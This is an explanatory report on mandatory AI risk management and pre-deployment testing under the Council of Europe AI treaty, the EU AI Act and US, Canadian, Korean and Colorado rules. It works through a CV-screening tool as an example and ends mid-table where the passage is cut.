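# Mandatory risk management and pre-deployment testing of AI systems under treaties and national laws

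## What is a legal duty to manage AI risk, and whom does it bind?

A legal duty to manage AI risk requires whoever builds or uses an AI system to find out, before release or first use, what harm it could do, and then to reduce that harm and keep watching for it. Canada's federal government adopted an early version for its own departments in 2019, but most of these duties date from 2024 or later. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of them, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Five weeks later the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. Since then legislators have repealed some duties and postponed others, so a duty can become law years before anyone has to comply with it.

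### The basic terms

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the AI Act, contains the fullest set of legal definitions. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. This definition covers software that ranks job applicants using what it learned from past hiring, but not a program that sorts applications by date of arrival.

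A developer is anyone who builds an AI system or model, such as the firm that wrote the ranking software. The Act uses a narrower term, provider, which covers the firm if it markets the software or puts it into service under its own name. A company that commissions the software and sells it under its own brand is also a provider, even though it wrote none of the code. A bank that uses the software to rank its applicants is a deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system in its own work. Public bodies can be providers or deployers, and a ministry that builds a tool for its own staff is both.

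The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), but also counts good consequences. If the ranking software wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in a thousand, the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent and the severity is how badly missing out on the job affects the applicant.

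The formula doesn't specify how to count probability or how to combine it with severity. The same software will almost certainly wrong someone among ten thousand qualified applicants, so the probability depends on whether one counts by applicant or by system. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.1 for both a one-in-ten chance of a harm scored at 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm scored at 100, yet few people would treat these risks alike. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implies putting severity first. They note that the Commission has presented no specific method of calculation, and warn of "risk hacking", in which providers left to choose their own method may pick one that puts their system in a lower-risk category.

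Risk management means repeatedly identifying risks, evaluating them, reducing them and monitoring what remains. The software firm manages risk when it finds that its ranking penalises career breaks, retrains the model and checks it again every quarter. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may affect, how badly, and how likely that is. It is written before the system is used and updated afterwards. The bank's assessment would cover how the ranking affects older or disabled applicants and who can overturn a rejection.

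Verification compares a system with its written specification, as when the firm confirms that the same application always gets the same score. Validation, in the definition that NIST takes from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, means showing by objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The bank would validate the ranking by showing that the top-ranked applicants do the work well in its own branches. A system can pass verification but fail validation. The AI Act, however, uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, to mean data for tuning a system during development. It uses "testing data" for the data that independently check performance before release.

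In a conformity assessment, a provider shows, alone or through an outside body, that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems are those in the categories subject to the Act's full set of requirements. These categories include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The firm with the ranking software would therefore have to assemble its test results and technical documents, and declare that the product meets the requirements, before selling it in the EU.

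### Four layers of rules

Whom the duty binds depends on the kind of legal text that contains it. A treaty binds states. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires them to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it binds a software firm only through the law of a country that has ratified it. For private companies, a state may apply the treaty's provisions directly or secure the same outcomes by other means, according to the OECD's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

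A statute binds companies and any public agencies it covers, and a regulator or court can enforce it. The EU's AI Act has this force in every member state without national legislation, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has it within Korea. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters that they should now settle compliance before launching a product there. Statutes are harder to undo than government memoranda, but legislatures do repeal them. In 2024, Colorado passed what its supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The new law drops the requirement to conduct impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado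 AI Act* (2026).

An executive instruction binds only the agencies that answer to whoever issued it. The main American example is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known by its number as memorandum M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal administration. It covers high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI and complete an impact assessment before using it, and must stop any use that falls short of the memorandum's minimum practices, unless their chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

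The memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's software has no claim under it. It affects vendors mainly through what agencies require when they buy. It is also easy to replace, since M-25-21 itself rescinded a memorandum that was only a year old. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the same kind of instrument. A consultation paper by the Government of Canada explains that Treasury Board directives set mandatory requirements for federal organisations.

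A technical standard binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it. Two voluntary texts matter most here. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and assign responsibility.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for and whom it may affect.
- **Measure:** test and monitor.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, and respond to them.

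NIST does not intend these as a checklist or a fixed sequence, according to its *AI RMF Core* (2023). The other text, ISO/IEC 42001, comes from the two main international standards organisations and sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. NIST's comparison of the two texts shows that the ISO standard has separate clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and system impact assessment. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not establish that a particular product is safe.

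Laws borrow from such texts in different ways. Colorado's 2024 statute named both as benchmarks for a deployer's risk management programme, but that reference lapsed with the statute. The EU uses a more formal device, the harmonised standard. A provider that follows this kind of European technical standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A provider may prove compliance another way, but must then make the whole case itself. This arrangement gives voluntary texts a good deal of weight. When the standards for high-risk AI systems ran late, the EU postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites that delay among its reasons, along with the slow creation of national supervisory bodies.

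### Three older models

Little of this legal approach is new. Gasiola and colleagues trace the concept of risk in EU law to rules on environmental, health and safety hazards, where the precautionary principle justified preventive measures before the science was certain.

The requirement to test before sale comes from product safety law. Before selling a lift or a medical device in the EU, its maker must show that it meets the legal requirements, keep a technical file that proves it, and affix the CE mark. For more dangerous products, an independent body examines the evidence. The AI Act adopts this system, including the CE mark, but it suits AI imperfectly because a lift does much the same thing in every building, while software that ranks applicants may work well on one group and badly on another. Product safety law also developed mainly to deal with physical injury, so it is less useful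 for preventing discrimination or unfair trials.

The requirement to study a project's effects before approving it comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency planning a major project such as a dam must first describe its likely effects and the alternatives, and let the public comment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act requires a procedure but not a particular outcome, so an agency that has properly studied the damage may still go ahead. Many AI impact assessment requirements likewise don't dictate what must be decided after the study.

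Data protection law applied this kind of study to people and their rights. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required an organisation to carry out its own data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for individuals. If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The United States has had a narrower version, the privacy impact assessment, under a 2002 statute, and M-25-21 directs agencies to draw on these assessments where relevant.

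### Process, result and approval

Duties with similar names can require different things. A process duty requires certain steps. For example, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before putting an automated decision system into production. The assessment is a scored questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An inspector can easily tell whether the department has completed the questionnaire. It is harder to tell whether anyone thought hard about the answers, and a system can still be unsafe after the department has completed the form.

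A result duty requires the AI system itself to meet a standard. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to bring residual risk, the risk that remains after measures to reduce it, down to an acceptable level. The Act leaves the first judgement of what is acceptable to the provider, so in practice this duty may demand little more than a well-documented process. Some result duties are stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no adequate safeguards against them. A provider can hardly know whether the ban covers its image generator without testing it.

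An approval duty requires permission before use, and for AI it is the least common of the three. The EU's 2026 list of systems that outside bodies may assess covers AI in regulated products and only three stand-alone uses: biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The provider of the hiring software would therefore assess its own system. Canada goes further for its own departments. The Government of Canada's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, requires specific authority from the Treasury Board for systems with a very high impact, the top level of its scale. M-25-21 contains a weaker form, in which the agency in effect gives itself permission. A reviewer within the agency who took no part in development comments on the impact assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk.

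### The main instruments in December 2026

Several of the broadest duties do not yet apply. Under its final clauses, the treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, so the treaty cannot bind anyone before February 2027. The AI Act's high-risk duties start later than that.

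| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires before release or use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | States that ratify | Repeated risk and impact assessments, with measures to reduce harm | Not in force; 21 signatories, one known ratification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers, private and public | Risk management, testing and conformity assessment by providers; an impact assessment by certain deployers | Apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
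| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering AI products or services in Korea | For high-impact AI, as Korean law defines it: risk management plans, user safeguards, human oversight | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of automated decision-making technology | No impact assessment | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
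| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies; the testing and assessment duties exempt the intelligence community | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | In force; the deadline for documenting compliance passed in April 2026 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | A published Algorithmic Impact Assessment | In force; amended in June 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Recommends mapping, measuring and managing risks | Version 1.0 under revision |
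| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | For organisations that adopt it: risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment | Published in 2023; open to certification |

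## What does the Council of Europe's AI treaty require of states?

The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires states to have measures for finding and reducing the harm that AI systems can do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty, number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each state decides much of what its measures contain, but how much varies from clause to clause.

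The treaty's loose form was deliberate. In December 2020 a Council of Europe committee published a feasibility study that described two main models for a treaty. An ordinary convention would contain concrete obligations and give rights to individuals and companies, while a framework convention would set out broad principles and let states choose how to apply them. According to Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the study gave three arguments for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

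### Article 16, paragraph by paragraph

Article 16 contains the risk management duty. Its first paragraph requires each party (a state, or the EU, bound by the treaty) to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose. Suppose a welfare ministry uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. Identifying a risk means noticing that the software may flag foreign-born claimants too often. Assessing it means estimating how often that will happen and how a wrongly stopped payment affects a household. The ministry could prevent some harm by retraining the software, and mitigate the rest by having an official check each flag before any payment stops.

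The treaty does not bind ministries directly, but obliges the state to "adopt or maintain" measures that make them meet its requirements. The word "maintain" allows a state to rely on rules it already has. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the measures can also be guidance, circulars and others without legal force. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the fullest published account of what the drafters meant.

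Paragraph 2 lists seven elements that the measures must contain. It also requires the measures to be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", so a state may demand more of a system used in benefit decisions than of one that sorts a ministry's post. A state can write risk categories into law itself or leave the grading to the organisations that build and use the systems. Under the explanatory report, a state can also limit assessments by those organisations to categories of system that it has defined in advance.

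| Element | What the state's measures must do | What the wording leaves to the state |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Context | Take "due account" of a system's context and intended use | How much account is due |
| (b) Severity and probability | Take "due account" of both for potential impacts | The scale, and how to combine the two |
| (c) Affected people | Consider "where appropriate" the perspectives of stakeholders, above all people whose rights are at stake | When to seek their views, and how |
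| (d) Repetition | Apply "iteratively" throughout the system's lifecycle | The interval between reviews |
| (e) Monitoring | Include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts | Who monitors, and by what method |
| (f) Documentation | Cover risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | Whether the public sees the documents |
| (g) Testing | Require tests "where appropriate" before first use and after significant modification | Which systems, which tests and what counts as a pass |

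The explanatory report lists how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed as factors in severity, which the treaty text does not mention. If the ministry wrongly stops a benefit but repays it within a week, the harm is less severe than if the loss leads to an eviction. The report also allows an assessment to count a system's expected benefits to society. A state could therefore accept a serious risk to a few people because the system helps many others, within the limits of the state's other human rights obligations.

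Only consultation and testing have their own "where appropriate" qualifier. A party that required no documentation of AI risks from any public body would clearly breach the treaty, but one that required no tests for one kind of system could argue that it had judged testing inappropriate there, and the treaty contains no criterion for proving it wrong. It could hardly argue this for every system, because states must interpret treaties in good faith and such a reading would leave the clause without effect.

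The treaty also does not define a significant modification. If the ministry retrains its fraud software on a new year's claims, the state decides whether that calls for a new test. The explanatory report gives little guidance on the tests, beyond saying that they may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. States that want a ready-made procedure can use HUDERIA, a separate, voluntary assessment method from the Council of Europe.

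Paragraph 3 requires parties to have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts "are adequately addressed". This is a duty to try, so a wrongly stopped benefit does not in itself put the state in breach of the paragraph. Parties also "should" document adverse impacts and use them to inform risk management. In treaties, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "shall" an obligation, but paragraph 2 already makes documenting impacts compulsory.

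Paragraph 4 concerns uses of AI that may be too harmful to allow. A party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state therefore decides which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is the right response. The treaty itself prohibits no particular use, whereas the EU AI Act lists prohibited practices. According to the explanatory report, states should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, and should provide for reviewing any ban later in case someone finds a way to reduce the risk.

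### Public bodies and private companies

Under Article 3, the treaty applies to activities at any stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, that could interfere with the rights and institutions the treaty protects. The article sets different terms for public and private actors.

A party must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The explanatory report counts municipalities, independent public agencies and private persons exercising official powers as public authorities. It also includes contractors and public procurement in the treaty's scope. If a city pays a company to run software that ranks applicants for social housing, the treaty covers that software as fully as if the city ran it.

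For all other private actors, such as a bank that uses software to rank job applicants, a party "shall address risks and impacts" either by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty, which include Article 16, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the explanatory report, a party that takes the second option does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or even voluntary measures.

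The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database differ in how much they commit to. Norway applies Chapters II to VI to private actors in a single sentence. The EU also applies these chapters to private actors, but it names the AI Act as its instrument for doing so and adds that other EU law may contribute. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" but names none. When it signed, its digital ministry described the treaty as principles for lawmaking and for AI in the public sector, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025).

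The choice could matter a lot for the bank. Norway will need measures covering every element of Article 16 as it applies to private employers, though it can choose their legal form. Ukraine could argue that a voluntary code for banks is enough. In the EU, the bank's duties will come from the AI Act, because the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the Act and other relevant EU law, according to its decision to sign, which Stoyanova quotes. A company in the EU therefore has no separate treaty duties.

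This arrangement could leave a gap, because the treaty could enter into force before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The EU would then owe other parties the treaty's protections against private-sector AI before its own main risk management rules took effect. Until they did, it would have to rely on other law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

### Security, defence and research

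A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. The exclusion depends on the activity's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. It comes with the "understanding" that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not define national security interests, so each government has some room to decide what to exclude.

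The explanatory report is meant to keep the exclusion narrow. If an intelligence agency and a welfare office use the same data-matching system, the exclusion covers only the agency's security work. The treaty also covers ordinary policing, including investigations of threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake. However, it is hard for outsiders to check whether a system really serves national security, because the relevant facts are often secret.

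The treaty entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence", without the conditions it attaches to the exclusion for national security. The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

Research and development fall outside the treaty as long as the system is "not yet made available for use" and testing it has no potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a medical triage model on its own servers is normally exempt, but the treaty applies if the company tries the model on real patients whose treatment depends on the result. The exclusion can cover the tests that the treaty requires before a system's first use, but according to the explanatory report, once the system becomes available for use, its design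 and development must in principle comply as well. A state can therefore require evidence of earlier tests as a condition of release.

### Supervision without a court

Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one domestic oversight mechanism that works "independently and impartially" and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This is some of the treaty's firmest language, with no "where appropriate" qualifier. However, the explanatory report interprets independence broadly enough to allow an oversight unit inside a government body.

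Where a system may significantly affect human rights, the treaty's Article 14 also requires measures that give affected people enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and an effective way to complain to the authorities. A claimant whose benefit the fraud software helped to stop would need to know that software was involved and roughly why it flagged the claim. The duty applies only as far as a state's existing international obligations require remedies and its legal system allows.

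International supervision is light. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, on how it applies the treaty within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference will decide the format of the reports. It can identify problems, recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes, but its recommendations are not legally binding, according to the treaty's explanatory report. It has no fixed schedule of meetings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body.

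If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty does not give any court power over such disputes, and it does not provide for fines. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

### Two ratifications so far

The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented that March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify on 28 October 2026 (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's list omits this ratification because it dates from a few days earlier.

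The treaty needs three more ratifications to reach the required five. At least two must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Even if all three arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. The 27 EU countries have not signed individually, so the most likely candidates are the fourteen other Council of Europe members that have signed but not ratified, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

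The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, and the State Department presented it as a baseline for governments' own use of AI. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed neither a US ratification nor a US declaration on private companies. Signing commits a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but doesn't commit it to carrying out Article 16.

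US ratification might change less than it appears. Federal agencies already have to test high-impact AI and assess its effects under memorandum M-25-21, which the United States could cite as a measure it "maintains" under the treaty. The only reservation the treaty allows lets a federal country limit its obligations to fit its constitution, provided that the central government remains bound. If the United States used it, the federal government would have to inform states such as California of the provisions within their powers and encourage them to act, but would not have to compel them.

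### Is the treaty too flexible to bind?

Critics complain that the treaty's wording is too flexible to bind anyone and that it leaves out the private sector. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators had reduced the concrete level of protection, especially by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. The official record does not show which governments wanted this, because the published documents from the ten plenary sessions omit states' positions and the drafting group met confidentially.

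The complaint about flexibility is partly right, because the treaty binds states more tightly to having procedures than to making them good. An outside observer could check whether a party has an oversight body, has filed its report and declaration, and requires public bodies to document and monitor AI risks. A party that did none of this would be in breach on any reading. It would be harder to show that a party's tests are too weak or that it consults too few people, even though testing and consultation are the duties most likely to reveal a dangerous system before release.

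Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract duties need not be weak. Unlike the AI Act, the treaty does not tie its duties to defined risk categories. It requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, which supplies much of the detail the treaty lacks. Stoyanova also argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of that law, since the European Court of Human Rights regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. If the Court does the same with the AI treaty, the treaty could have real force in Europe, because the Court's judgments bind the states they concern. It would have much less effect in Canada or Japan, which are outside the Court's jurisdiction. Its force also depends on future cases, since by Stoyanova's own account human rights standards for AI are not yet precise.

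The complaint about the private sector is stronger. A party that chooses "other appropriate measures" may use voluntary ones, and any party can amend its declaration "at any time". According to the explanatory report, the drafters expected states that chose the weaker option to move towards fuller regulation, but the treaty does not stop a state from moving the other way. Still, two of the three early declarations apply the treaty's rules to companies, and the EU's covers 27 countries. Most signatories had made no declaration by late October 2026, however, and the countries with the largest AI companies may well choose differently.

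Defenders reply that a framework treaty is meant to set a minimum standard. Article 22 allows any party to give wider protection, as the EU does in its AI Act. The treaty requires little new from a country that already has strong laws, since it creates no new human rights and accepts existing measures. It could change more for a signatory with no rules on AI, which would have to arrange documentation, monitoring and oversight for its public bodies.

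They also argue that loose terms attract countries that would refuse strict ones. Five of the eleven outside states that joined the negotiations have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the five had ratified the treaty by the end of October 2026. When it opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Secretary General hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", Eunews reported. More than two years later, only two are known. Slow starts are not unusual. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985, but all 46 member states and nine others eventually ratified it.

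The claim that the treaty will become stricter over time through its Conference of the Parties is the hardest to support from the text. The Conference can propose amendments, but the Committee of Ministers must approve them and every party must then accept them. Any one government can therefore block a change, so the treaty becomes harder to strengthen as more parties join.

According to the explanatory report, the amendment procedure is mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and major changes are expected to take the form of separate protocols. Protocols can work, but they can be slow. The data protection convention's main overhaul was an amending protocol in 2018, 37 years after the convention opened for signature.

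## What must a provider do before a high-risk AI system enters the EU market?

Before a high-risk AI system enters the EU market, its provider must reduce the system's risks, test it, document it and show in a conformity assessment that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider must then sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, set both dates and rewrote several of the duties.

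Suppose the firm whose software ranks a bank's job applicants does so by screening their CVs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, drawing on a project with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The tool extracts details from each CV, converts them into numbers that a computer can compare, scores how well they match the job description, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. In this tool, a language model from an outside supplier does much of the processing, an arrangement that is common in the industry and makes compliance harder.

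The Act binds the firm even if it has no office in the EU, because it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market. A bank that built the same tool for its own recruiters would have to finish the work before first using it.

### Is the tool high-risk?

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the AI Act, as set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The first covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, where the product needs an outside assessment. AI that controls a lift's brakes could qualify. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and specifically systems that "analyse and filter job applications", so the CV tool falls within it.

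A listed system can still escape the category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common layout.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
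- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and gives performance at work as an example. A tool that scores applicants' suitability for a job almost certainly does this. The firm could probably still claim the exemption for a separate product that only reformats CVs.

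The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The draft's high-risk examples include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, and the employment category also covers freelancers and platform workers, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a human makes that decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

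Providers classify their own systems, but a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before sale, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form, which no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. A journalist or rejected applicant can therefore see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

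### Finding and reducing the risks

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. It sets out four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
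3. Evaluate other risks that come to light from monitoring the system after sale.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks.

A system's "intended purpose" includes the uses the provider describes in its sales materials as well as its instructions. If a provider advertises in a brochure that its system automatically rejects unsuitable applicants, the provider cannot later describe automatic rejection as misuse.

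Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy recruiter might never open the CVs below the top twenty, or a manager might use the scores to decide whom to make redundant. Misuse can also result from interaction with other AI systems, so the firm should consider what happens when its tool processes thousands of CVs written by chatbots.

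The wording on misuse is slightly inconsistent. Step four refers only to risks identified in step one, which concerns intended use, but a later paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks from all the steps as far as technically feasible. A provider that found a serious misuse risk could therefore hardly ignore it.

Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design and development or by supplying adequate technical information. The firm must therefore deal with a ranking that penalises career breaks, but not with a bank's decision to lay off its recruiters.

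Under the Act, the firm cannot rely on a warning in the manual for a problem it could fix by changing the tool. Suppose the tool marks down applicants who have taken time off to care for children. The firm must first try to remove this effect, for example by retraining the tool. If some of the effect remains, the firm should add controls, such as sending every CV with a career break to a recruiter. It must also give customers information about the risk and, where appropriate, training. The firm has to consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter if a bank used it to choose apprentices.

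### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider judges this first, but an authority may disagree once the system is on sale. The Act does not prescribe a method for either party to use.

The estimated risk can depend on the method used. Suppose that the firm examines 300 rejections and finds that none was wrong. It could estimate the probability of a wrongful rejection as zero, or it could use the highest rate reasonably consistent with the sample, which is about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the tool rejects 100,000 people a year, the first method predicts no wrongful rejections, while the second allows for up to about 1,000. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the first method gives providers a reason to collect little data, because it assigns a probability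 of zero to any harm that nobody has looked for.

Severity is even harder to measure, because harms to fundamental rights have no common unit. When the Commission assessed the impact of the AI Act, it concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead of pricing them. A lost interview at one bank would then rank below exclusion from every bank that uses the same tool, and no one would have to say how many times worse the exclusion is.

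The provider must then combine probability and severity. The textbook approach is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm, *P(E)*, by its severity, *s(E)*, and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ *P(E)* × *s(E)*

This approach can score a severe but unlikely harm no higher than a mild but common one, so a provider that prioritizes severity could reach a different conclusion about the same system. Gasiola and colleagues recommend calculating probability under several interpretations. An authority could then see whether a system is acceptable under all of them or only under the one that suits the provider.

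Leaving the standard open is reasonable, because a single threshold would not suit both a CV tool and a system that helps judges research the law. Makers of medical devices have also long set their own criteria for acceptable risk. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because an outside body reviews the manufacturer's reasoning before sale for many devices but not for hiring software, and because injuries are easier to count than unfair rejections.

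Other laws limit which risks a provider can treat as acceptable. An employer breaks EU equality law if it uses a tool that puts women at an unjustified disadvantage, however low the provider scored the risk, so the provider can hardly call that outcome acceptable. The Act offers much less help with the many errors that are unfair but lawful.

A provider can therefore make a defensible judgement without a prescribed method, especially if it fixes its method before seeing the results and explains what would have changed its conclusion. However, two honest providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, and little in the Act would help an authority choose between them. The Commission has a mandate to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including this one, which may still provide a common method.

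### Testing against thresholds fixed in advance

Under Article 9, the provider must test the system to find the best measures for reducing risk and to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider should test during development where appropriate, and must always do so before sale or first use.

The most demanding testing requirement is that tests use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider must decide what to measure, and what result counts as a pass, before running the test.

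For example, the firm might decide that the tool must shortlist qualified women at no less than 95 per cent of the rate for qualified men. In the test, the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 qualified men and 270 of 1,000 qualified women. The women's rate is 90 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the firm could decide afterwards that 90 per cent was good enough, or switch to a measure on which the gap looked smaller, such as the average score.

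The rule does not stop the firm from setting an easy target. The Act sets no metrics or minimum scores, and a firm that chose 70 per cent would have to defend the figure only if an authority asked. An inspector could at least check whether the firm set the target before testing, because the technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

A firm that wants more realistic evidence can try the tool on real applicants before sale. The firm needs a testing plan approved by the national authority and, normally, the applicants' informed consent. The Omnibus extended this option to providers of AI in products such as medical devices, who previously could not use it under the Act.

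### Data, documents and oversight

Articles 10 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the provider's organisation. Punzi and colleagues broke down Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for a recruitment tool, which gives some idea of the work involved. The examples in the table are partly based on theirs.

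| Article | What it requires | What the firm might do |
|---|---|---|
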